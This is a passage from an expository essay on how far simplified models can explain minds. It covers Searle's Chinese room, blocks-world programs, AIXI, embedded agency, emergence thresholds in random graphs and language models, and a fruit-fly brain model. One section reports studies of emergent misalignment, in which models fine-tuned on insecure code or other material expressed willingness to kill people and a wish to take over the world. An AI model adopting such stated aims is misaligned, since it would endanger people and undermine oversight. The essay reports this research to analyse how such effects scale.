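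### Searle's rejoinder

Searle replies that size and speed are irrelevant. One man working through the steps in sequence can carry out any computation that a parallel network can, so if he doesn't understand Chinese by computing, the network doesn't either. Searle grants that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but says computation would have nothing to do with it. He also rejects the comparison with light. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists could investigate, whereas a symbol, considered purely as a symbol, can only bring about the next step of the program. In the room, he could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves while an onlooker took them for stock market predictions, and he thinks nothing in the symbols themselves would determine who was right.

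In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle replied to Dennett that *Fast Thinking* presupposes behaviourism, because it assumes that a system that behaves as if it had a mind must have one.

If it is a logical truth, as Searle claims, that symbols alone can't have meaning, then the size of the room makes no difference, but the room isn't evidence for anything either. The Churchlands complain that this premise about symbols already carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion. Other critics deny that a running computer is only symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers, which argues that a recipe is only symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle answers that a computer's hardware does have physical powers, but that believers in strong AI can't appeal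 to them because they hold that the hardware doesn't matter.

Searle's chess example also seems to depend on imagining a short exchange. Anyone can read a single slip of paper as a chess move, but to read a year of conversation as a series of legal games, someone would probably need a codebook about as long as the conversation. A Chinese reader needs only to know Chinese. This suggests that the rival readings are not equally good, though Searle would say that it still doesn't give the symbols any meaning, and he may be right.

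This dispute matters less than its intensity suggests to people who want to understand a mind through a model. Searle points out that models always leave some features out, and that nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that stand for water molecules. He thinks a program could simulate thought without thinking. Such a program might still explain how people think, just as von Neumann's proof did not have to reproduce itself to explain reproduction.

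### Worlds made of blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids. If a user told it to pick up a block that had something on top, it would work out that it had to clear the top first, move the objects with a simulated arm, and later explain why it had moved them. Several programs of the time worked in such "blocks worlds". Their builders had mainly simplified the surroundings, hoping that a program that could cope with a tiny world could be extended to bigger ones.

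In his 1972 book, as Churchland and Churchland summarise it, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the showpiece programs of the day lacked the vast store of unspoken background knowledge that every person has, and the common sense to draw on the relevant part of it as circumstances change. He later argued that a blocks world isn't a small piece of the real world, because everyday situations don't divide into self-contained pieces.

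Most researchers thought that larger machines and better programs would deal with this. But progress slowed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Churchlands recall that the more a program knew, the harder it became to retrieve just the relevant facts in time. Searching through everything took too long, and rules of thumb for relevance worked poorly.

Some arithmetic shows why nobody would notice this in a small world. With ten blocks, there are only 90 possible facts of the form "this block is on that one", so a program can check them all after every move. Cherniak estimated that a human mind holds about three million items, which make 4.5 trillion pairs. At a million pairs a second, a program would need 52 days to check whether the items in each pair bear on each other. A program can behave sensibly in a blocks world without facing the difficulty that makes sensible behaviour hard elsewhere,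 so a method that works perfectly there can be useless outside it.

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett defends using oversimplified models of the mind. He imagines a team modelling how a creature plans its actions. Instead of modelling the whole visual system, they use an "oracle" that gives the planner one of only 256 reports about its surroundings, or eight bits of information. The team is betting that the planner will still behave roughly like a dog or a five-year-old. The bet isn't absurd, because people seem to use only a tiny fraction of what their senses could tell them. If it fails, Dennett says, the team should look for a different oversimplification.

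### Whole creatures, from the iguana to the earwig

Nine years earlier, in *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, Dennett (1978) had suggested modelling a complete creature much simpler than a human. Unlike a blocks-world program, which has a fragment of human ability and no body or needs, such a creature has to perceive, decide and act. It could be invented, such as a three-wheeled iguana from Mars, so that the modeller would not spend too long on the details of a real animal's eyes. Fitzpatrick's *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* describes a later model in this spirit, designed by Randall Beer. Beer's simulated agent had many biologically relevant features but did not closely resemble any real animal. He used simulated evolution to produce visually guided behaviours, and suggested that researchers could analyse the results to see what role, if any, internal representations play.

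Building such creatures has an advantage over observing them. Dennett borrows a "law" from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, which says that it is much easier to work out what a machine will do if you built its insides than to work out the insides of a machine you have only watched. This is true of a creature with a few hand-wired circuits, but Bonini's firm shows that it stops being true when the machine gets complicated. In *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, a commentary on research into how toads catch prey, Dennett (1987) also suggested that a real animal, the toad, might be the first creature whose whole brain scientists could understand.

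In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives an evolutionary reason for starting with simple animals. He notes that much of what human intelligence developed from is still present in other animals, and studying it may constrain theories of human thought. He adds that much landmark research on thought reflected the limits of the computers available, which people then mistook for principles.

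Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, doubts that models of simple creatures can be extended all the way to human intelligence. He grants that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, because a creature whose senses pick out the right properties of its surroundings can simply react to them. But he argues that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts, because some kinds of perception and learning require them or are much easier with them. This threshold is more a matter of organisation than of size. If Kirsh is right, neither a perfect model of one earwig nor a model of a million would explain anything that depends on concepts.

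Brooks's point still partly holds despite this objection. Humans also steer and keep their balance, and a model of a simple animal may well explain how. The fly's compass is a case where studying a whole, simple nervous system was useful. But knowing how people keep track of a heading doesn't explain how they follow directions to the station.

### What many simple units changed

Large language models, which reached a wide public in late 2022, eventually achieved the broad ability that blocks-world programmers had hoped for. They converse about almost anything, write software and prove theorems. Their units are about as crude as the ones the Churchlands described in 1990, and engineers obtained these abilities by using enormous numbers of them and training them on enormous amounts of text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts these models with the AI researcher Roger Schank's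 program, which Searle originally had in mind. That program used a hand-built database to answer a few questions about what had happened in a restaurant.

This is encouraging for models with simplified parts, because the units produced fluent conversation without ion channels or brain chemistry. The Churchlands had said that it was an empirical question which features of a brain matter for thought, and that demanding all of them would be like demanding that an artificial flying machine lay eggs. The results have favoured simple parts, at least for behaviour.

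Scaled-down models hold up less well against the threshold argument. The Churchlands used a small three-layer network to make several points that also hold for large ones. For example, such a network can lose some of its connections without much harm, and it stores what it has learned across many weights. But experiments on it could not have shown what a network with billions of weights would be able to do. The large networks also had far more data and better training methods, so their success doesn't show that the number of units made the difference.

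The closest thing to a coarse-grained model in this history is a hand-written summary of what people know, such as a script of what normally happens in a restaurant. Such summaries produced broad competence less successfully than networks that learn from text. Dreyfus was right that the missing background knowledge was vast, although he thought symbol-manipulating rules could never supply it and said less about networks that pick it up from text. Neither the failure of hand-written summaries nor the success of these networks settles how people converse, since a language model may do so by quite different means.

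The same history counts against reading Dennett's and Brooks's proposals as a claim that engineers must build simple artificial animals before they can build systems with more advanced abilities. Language models learned to discuss philosophy without first learning to walk. But evolution produced simple animals long before humans, so a biologist who wants to explain human minds still has reason to study simpler ones.

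### Is reasoning like momentum or like fitness?

Other researchers simplify the thinker by making it perfect. The best-known example is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating its environment, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest. AIXI is a small model in the sense that its definition takes only a few lines of mathematics, but it is more powerful than any possible mind, and no computer can run it.

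In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) compared two scientific concepts to examine whether a theory like this can help us understand real minds. Momentum is mass times velocity, a formula that holds for any everyday object. Evolutionary fitness is also a useful concept, but nobody can write down a formula for a particular organism's fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo used "realism about rationality" to name the mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum, so that a simple and powerful theory of it can be found. He was sceptical of this mindset. He did not count AIXI as such a theory, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology.

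The essay mattered to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who study idealised reasoning in the hope of making advanced AI safe. One reply from their side accepted that rationality is more like fitness but argued that this was not bad news, since biologists have built a good deal of theory on fitness. Kin selection shows how a short theory can take a complicated quantity as its input. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives tends to spread if r × B > C, where r is how closely the two animals are related, B is how many extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and C is how many the helper loses by giving it. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. Biologists can use this rule with estimates of B and C, without a formula for fitness.

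A more sceptical commenter asked how much anyone can build on an imprecise theory. Engineers build in layers of abstraction, and a search engine's designer can ignore logic gates because they almost never fail. Ten independent layers that each hold 99.99 per cent of the time will all hold at once 99.9 per cent of the time, but that figure drops to 35 per cent if each layer holds only 90 per cent of the time. The commenter granted that rough theories, such as those of business management, can guide work directly on top of them. But a theory of ideal reasoning could affect a finished AI system only by first changing machine learning, and the commenter doubted that an imprecise theory could be useful at that remove.

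Defenders answered that a good design allows for failures in the layer below, as a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail. They also said that an argument for a system's security can rest on a few assumptions that are each very likely, without an exact model of everything. This fairly describes good security engineering, but the assumptions have to be about the system that somebody builds, and the sceptic doubted that a theory so far removed from practice could supply them.

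The dispute never reached a clear result. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that lists the points at issue, notes that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo now holds a view very close to the realism he once criticised.

Treating a system as an agent can lead to wrong predictions about it. *Reducing Agents* borrows the example of a robot that scans its surroundings and fires a laser at anything blue. An observer might call it an agent that wants to get rid of blue. But if someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot does nothing about the lens and starts shooting at yellow things. The essay concludes that any agent model simpler than the robot's source code will be wrong in some situation. That claim is too strong, because much of the code may be redundant, but people who describe something as an agent should still find out where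 the description stops working.

### The cannonball defence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defends idealised agents in the dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. He imagines a world where engineers build ever larger rockets but nobody knows Newton's laws. A few mathematicians want to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. A critic objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. The mathematicians reply that people who can't solve even this problem don't yet understand what it would mean to aim a rocket at the Moon.

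The cannonball is a good example of how useful a simple model can be, because it explains what an orbit is while leaving out air, fuel and engines. In the model, a ball fired horizontally drops about 4.9 metres in the first second. The Earth's surface curves away by the same amount over 7.9 kilometres, so a ball moving at 7.9 kilometres a second keeps falling without getting any closer to the ground.

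The dialogue works because gravity dominates the motion of a spacecraft, which Yudkowsky's readers know and his imaginary engineers do not. Ngo was asking whether intelligence has anything like gravity, so the dialogue illustrates the hope but gives no evidence for it.

One researcher suggested that a simplified model should identify what drives a system and the main constraints that obstruct and direct it. This is a useful test. The cannonball has a driving force, gravity, and a constraint, the ground. Searle's room and the blocks worlds both left out the need to find the right response in time. AIXI has a driving force, the pursuit of reward, but it doesn't have to fit inside the world it thinks about, as every real mind does.

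In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) try to put that constraint back. They compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so she may also have to reason about herself. AIXI is a theory of Alexei. They use it partly as a foil and partly as an inspiration, because they feel they understand how Alexei works and would like to understand Emmy equally well.

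In one of their examples, an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, acts on what it finds, and takes the ten if it finds nothing. One sentence it might try to prove is "If I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing."

1. If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the five.
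2. It would then get five dollars, so the first half of the sentence would be true.
3. It would not take the ten, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the second half would be true as well.
4. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent can prove that this is so.
5. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true can prove the sentence itself.

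Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars. More thinking doesn't help, because the reasoning contains no mistake.

This agent provides an answer to one version of the threshold argument, though it isn't a realistic model of a person. Giving the agent more time to search causes the flaw, so a critic who expects a tiny model's flaws to disappear in a bigger one has to explain why this one would. The example also shows that "choose the action with the best result" has no obvious meaning for an agent that can predict its own choice.

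The difficulty may still come from what the model leaves out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that occasionally tries each action can eventually learn what follows from it, if it meets similar situations often enough. Animals learn a lot this way, and so do many artificial networks. Such learning doesn't help with a choice that an agent faces only once. Nobody has yet shown whether a mind that relies on experience as well as proof would make the same error in that case.

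## Whether new behaviour appears only above a certain size

The threshold argument starts from the premise that the behaviour worth explaining occurs only above some level of complexity. Thought experiments can't test this, because nobody can gradually enlarge an imaginary room and observe the result. Mathematicians can do something like this with random graphs, where the answer is exact, and engineers can do it with language models by training the same kind of network at many sizes.

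### A threshold with a one-line theory

A random graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between randomly chosen pairs. Two nodes belong to the same cluster if a chain of links connects them. In a graph with a million nodes and an average of c links per node, the largest cluster will almost certainly have fewer than a hundred nodes if c is 0.5. If c is 1.5, a single cluster contains about 58 per cent of the nodes, and if c is 2, about 80 per cent. This giant cluster first appears when c passes 1.

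A short calculation shows why. Let S be the share of nodes in the largest cluster. A node lies outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it. Each node has c links on average, and each link leads into the cluster with probability S, so a node has cS links into the cluster on average. When rare, independent events happen cS times on average, the chance that none happens is e^(−cS). This chance must equal the share of nodes outside the cluster, which is 1 − S. So

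S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. It is the only solution up to c = 1, but above 1 there is also a positive one, which gives the size of the giant cluster. For c = 1.5, the positive solution is about 0.58, since e^(−0.87) is about 0.42. The threshold has the same cause as the one in Turing's atomic pile. If each node leads on average to less than one new node, chains of links soon die out.

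A single scaled-down model blurs the threshold. Ten nodes with four links are below it (c = 0.8) but can form a cluster of five, while ten nodes with six links are above it (c = 1.2) but may form no cluster larger than three. At c = 1, the largest cluster in a graph of n nodes has roughly n^(2/3) nodes, which is almost half the graph when n is ten, a tenth when n is a thousand and a hundredth when n is a million. A series of graphs of increasing size would therefore show the threshold getting sharper.

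The equation is a coarse-grained model, with one variable in place of a million nodes, and it gives the threshold exactly. It is also simpler than the ten-node graph, which has 45 possible links. So a model with too few parts can fail to show a threshold that a model with few variables predicts. We can't use the equation to find which nodes are in the giant cluster, but we don't need to know that to explain why there is one. The equation also shows that the number of nodes is the wrong thing to count, since a million nodes with too few links have no giant cluster.

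Someone who had seen only graphs below the threshold could still work out where it is. Below c = 1, the cluster containing a randomly chosen node has on average 1/(1 − c) nodes, the same formula as for Turing's ideas. The average is 1.25 nodes when c is 0.2, 1.67 at 0.4, 2.5 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.8. Dividing 1 by these averages gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which lie on a straight line that reaches zero at c = 1. An observer who measured only S would see no sign of the threshold, because S is practically zero in all four graphs.

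*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) defines emergence as a system reorganising so that a new, often smaller description can predict its future without the microscopic details. This definition fits the example well. If thresholds in minds are like this, a short theory starts to work at the threshold, and it is a mistake to conclude from such thresholds that a mind can't be understood through much simpler models.

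### Abilities that small language models lacked

Engineers measure a language model's general quality by its loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the word that comes next. The loss falls smoothly as they add parameters, training text and computation, a regularity known as a scaling law. Some abilities did not seem to improve so smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They called them emergent and traced the idea to Anderson's essay.

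On a test of short sums and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On an exam called MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. GPT-3 failed a test of word meaning even with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design. A researcher with only small models would have missed these improvements, as the threshold argument predicts.

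But Wei and colleagues also warned that the same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored close to chance. Training models to follow written instructions at first helped only those with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. These results make it hard to state the threshold as a number of parameters.

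### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

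| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

When models get steadily better at arithmetic as they get larger, the ability seems to appear suddenly if the score counts only perfect answers, but not if it counts the number of wrong digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Ability on the longer answers appeared abruptly as size increased when only perfect answers counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers rescored the same answers by how many symbols were wrong. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. A short test can miss this ability, because a model that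 gets one question in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of its reported jumps appeared under just two of its 39 preferred scores, one that requires the output to match the target exactly and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. This would be stronger evidence if we knew how often tasks without jumps used the same two scores. They also tested the effect of scoring more directly, using multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps. When they rescored LaMDA by how much probability it gave the right option, the jumps disappeared.

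Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved with size even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. They noted that this did not explain why accuracy jumped or help predict the model size at which it would.

The random graph shows a limit of the objection. Its average cluster grows steadily below c = 1, but the threshold is still real, so a measure that improves in small models doesn't prove that nothing special happens in larger ones. We have to check how the smooth measure behaves at the supposed threshold. The average cluster size in the random graph grows without limit as c approaches 1, but in the arithmetic example, the accuracy of individual digits doesn't change suddenly at the point where perfect answers become common.

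### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on certain tasks, models begin to do well only once their loss, a measure of their error in predicting text, falls below a particular value. This held even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. Models of different sizes performed equally well at the same loss if they shared the same architecture and training text. The threshold therefore concerns how well a model predicts text, and adding parameters is only one way to improve that.

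For some tasks, researchers can show that a network needs a minimum number of parts. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, can't solve without a certain number of layers, regardless of how its answers are scored. Of these results, this one best supports the first premise, because it gives a reason why a smaller network must fail. It also shows that even a small model can cross some thresholds, since a few extra layers can be enough.

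Other jumps involve luck, because training starts from random weights and two networks of the same size can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on the loss for the worst digit.

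A gradual change can look like a jump when some networks of a given size succeed and others fail. If 40 per cent succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, the typical network goes from failure to success, though the odds have shifted only modestly. Researchers who train one large model of each size can't tell whether a new behaviour reflects a real jump or a gradual change in the odds.

Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Networks with a single layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were. As the researchers added layers, a group of successful networks suddenly appeared at three. But most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so the visible jump came well above the size at which success became possible.

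A larger share of relevant training data could also make up for a smaller model. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, partly reset each in a different way, and retrained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. When it made up more than 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around 25 per cent or higher. A model three times as large reached that level consistently with the 10 per cent mixture. The jump mostly reflected whether a copy had learned to answer in the right format, so it shows little about how models acquire knowledge.

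In another of their experiments, small networks were a misleading guide to larger ones. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, based on grammatical structure, and a shortcut based on word order. They were then tested on sentences where the rules gave different answers, so that a network would score 100 per cent if it followed the correct rule and 0 if it followed the shortcut. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent because they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent and a few scored 0, so the larger networks typically did follow one rule consistently.

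In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten of each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier in training, on average. In the model the researchers examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

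At the same moment, the model learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred only these attention patterns from the later copy to the earlier one, the earlier copy recovered most of the ability, so it already had nearly everything else it needed. In experiments with artificial data, networks made no progress on one task without help but learned it quickly when the researchers steered their attention to the right places. So a network may be big enough to carry out a solution but fail because training doesn't find it. A theory of what small networks can do would miss the difference between this kind of failure and a lack of capacity, and so would a critic who treats every failure of a small network as proof that it is too small.

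### Forecasting large models from small ones

Large models are expensive to train, so engineers use small ones to predict what large ones will do. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes two uses of small models: predicting how well a large model will score, and choosing between sets of training data. The second is easier, because a small model can rank two datasets correctly even if it performs very badly on the task.

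Test scores do not always improve predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. The setup also mattered, since performance on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved predictably in another that asked the questions differently.

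Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and α are constants for each test. If accuracy starts at 0.2 per cent and the right-hand side halves with every tenfold increase in computation, five such increases raise accuracy to 4, 20, 45, 67 and 82 per cent in turn. The same formula describes the whole curve, although the early part looks like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

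Krajewski and colleagues used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than any in the fit. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average across 12 tests, but by 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore works for an ability that has begun to show, but is of little use for predicting one that hasn't.

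To forecast further ahead, researchers need a measure that changes before the score does, as the average cluster size does in a random graph. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found some good candidates by recording how well models predicted each step of expert solutions to problems. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when shown the steps before it. With these measures, the researchers could use models of 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a billion-parameter model would do after training on them. Ranking the collections equally well by testing small models on the tasks themselves took about 10,000 times more computation. In a separate experiment, the measures roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's accuracy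 as its training computation grew 18-fold.

Small models seem unreliable partly because researchers train them carelessly. Before training a network, engineers choose settings such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The law was not visible when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, was visible but imprecise with 64, and was accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Small models therefore need more careful tuning, and a researcher who tunes every size equally casually will make the small ones look worse than they are. The researchers caution, however, that small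 errors compound when anyone uses such a law to predict exact losses at much larger sizes.

A small model can also be a misleading guide to a larger one when there is no threshold. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied how easily the preceding text influences what a model writes next, using models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest were four times better than the smallest at resisting false claims, but twice as prone to copying irrelevant words. Both trends followed smooth curves. Assuming that a large model behaves like a single small one would therefore be wrong on both measures, but comparing several small models would show the direction of each trend.

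### A behaviour with two different thresholds

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. In answers to questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It seemed that only large models would behave this way, since GPT-4o has an estimated 200 billion parameters.

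Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, then reproduced the effect in models with as few as about half a billion parameters, around one four-hundredth of that size. Training on material other than code can produce it at high rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, one trained on medical material, one on financial and one on sports. Each gave 1,344 answers to prompts on other subjects, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of these answers, respectively, showed emergent misalignment.

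With insecure code, the results depend much more on size. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code for comparison. They ran the experiment twice, from different random starting points. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, and another AI model rated the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, were significantly worse after insecure code in both runs. Three others were worse in only one run. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a capacity threshold, with consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters.

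Their figures look more like a trend than a threshold. The model with 235 billion parameters got worse by 1.02 points in one run and 1.21 in the other. A model with 70 billion got worse by 0.99 and 2.06, which is more on average, but the 0.99 was not statistically significant, so the effect didn't count as consistent. Requiring significance in both runs can make a gradual change look like a jump, just as requiring every digit to be right can. A less heavily trained version of the largest model, with the same number of parameters, showed the effect in only one run.

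The training material seems to matter at least as much as size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which a model with 32 billion parameters showed emergent misalignment about 42 per cent of the time after medical training but never after training on insecure code. A related model with 8 billion parameters showed it 0 to 9 per cent of the time after medical training. Size therefore matters for both kinds of material, but the behaviour does not begin at a single number of parameters. The length of training also matters. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 training steps but was not yet significantly misaligned.

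Small models can be very useful for studying emergent misalignment, as long as researchers choose suitable training material. But the behaviour may have a different cause in a large model, so reproducing it in a small one doesn't show that the small model can explain what happens inside the large one.

### What would confirm or refute a threshold

A claim that a behaviour needs a certain size is much easier to refute than to confirm. One smaller system that clearly shows the behaviour refutes it, while any number of failures may come from poor settings, unsuitable data or bad luck. Suppose each training run at some size has a one in ten chance of success. Ten runs will then all fail 35 per cent of the time, but 80 runs will all fail only about one time in 4,600.

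*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence should still hold after changes to the scoring method, test cases and prompt wording, and that researchers should look for a mechanism behind the new behaviour. The evidence from training suggests that they should also train many networks at each size, with settings chosen carefully for that size, and try other kinds of training data.

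The case for a threshold would be most convincing if every well-trained network below a certain size failed by every reasonable measure, success appeared within a narrow range of sizes, and a theory explained why fewer parts can't do the job. The retrieval problem comes closest, because its solution needs a minimum number of layers. GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't meet this standard, because the sudden improvement disappears when the answers are scored differently. Emergent misalignment doesn't show a threshold set by size alone, because different training material produces it in much smaller models.

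A threshold for one way of training can still be real and useful to know. An engineer with a fixed design and dataset may need a model of a certain size. But the threshold argument requires the stronger claim that no smaller system of any kind could show the behaviour, and very few of the abilities that once looked emergent have met that standard.

Even if a threshold were confirmed, small models might still reveal what lies beyond it. In a random graph, the right measurement below the threshold shows where it lies, and a one-line theory describes what happens above it. For language models, researchers have found useful early signs of some abilities but have no general theory for choosing which signs to look for, so a large model may still do something nobody predicted. Prediction is harder still for human minds, because researchers can't vary the size of a person's brain and compare the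 results.

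## How much detail models of brains can leave out

Neuroscientists can test how much detail a brain model needs by leaving out one kind of detail and comparing the result with a living animal or a fuller model.

### A fly's brain built from identical neurons

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of an adult fruit fly's central brain built from simplified neurons. The model is based on the fly's connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, and simulates 127,400 neurons with more than 50 million synapses. Every simulated neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, except for how it connects and whether it excites or inhibits other cells.

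The researchers took every number in the model from earlier work except the strength of a single synapse, which they set themselves. At that strength, a spike arriving through one synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts. A resting cell's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, which takes spikes through about 160 synapses at once. Which signals get through therefore depends largely on the pattern of connections.

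When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. In the model, driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those lifted it too. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team tested, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent excluding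 this screen.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a little-known class of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would stop a fly from extending its proboscis towards weak sugar but not towards strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, though nobody has yet checked this in a fly.

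The failures mostly involved things the model omits. Its neurons are all silent until something drives them, so inhibiting an undriven neuron has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed the effect of the Phantom cell type, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also lacks neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells without a direct synapse. It wrongly predicted that the Usnea cell type would not matter for feeding. When the researchers disrupted a gene for processing neuropeptides in those cells, the effect was the same as silencing them. Other omissions include the shapes of neurons, their different receptors, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

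### Adding a nerve cord and a body

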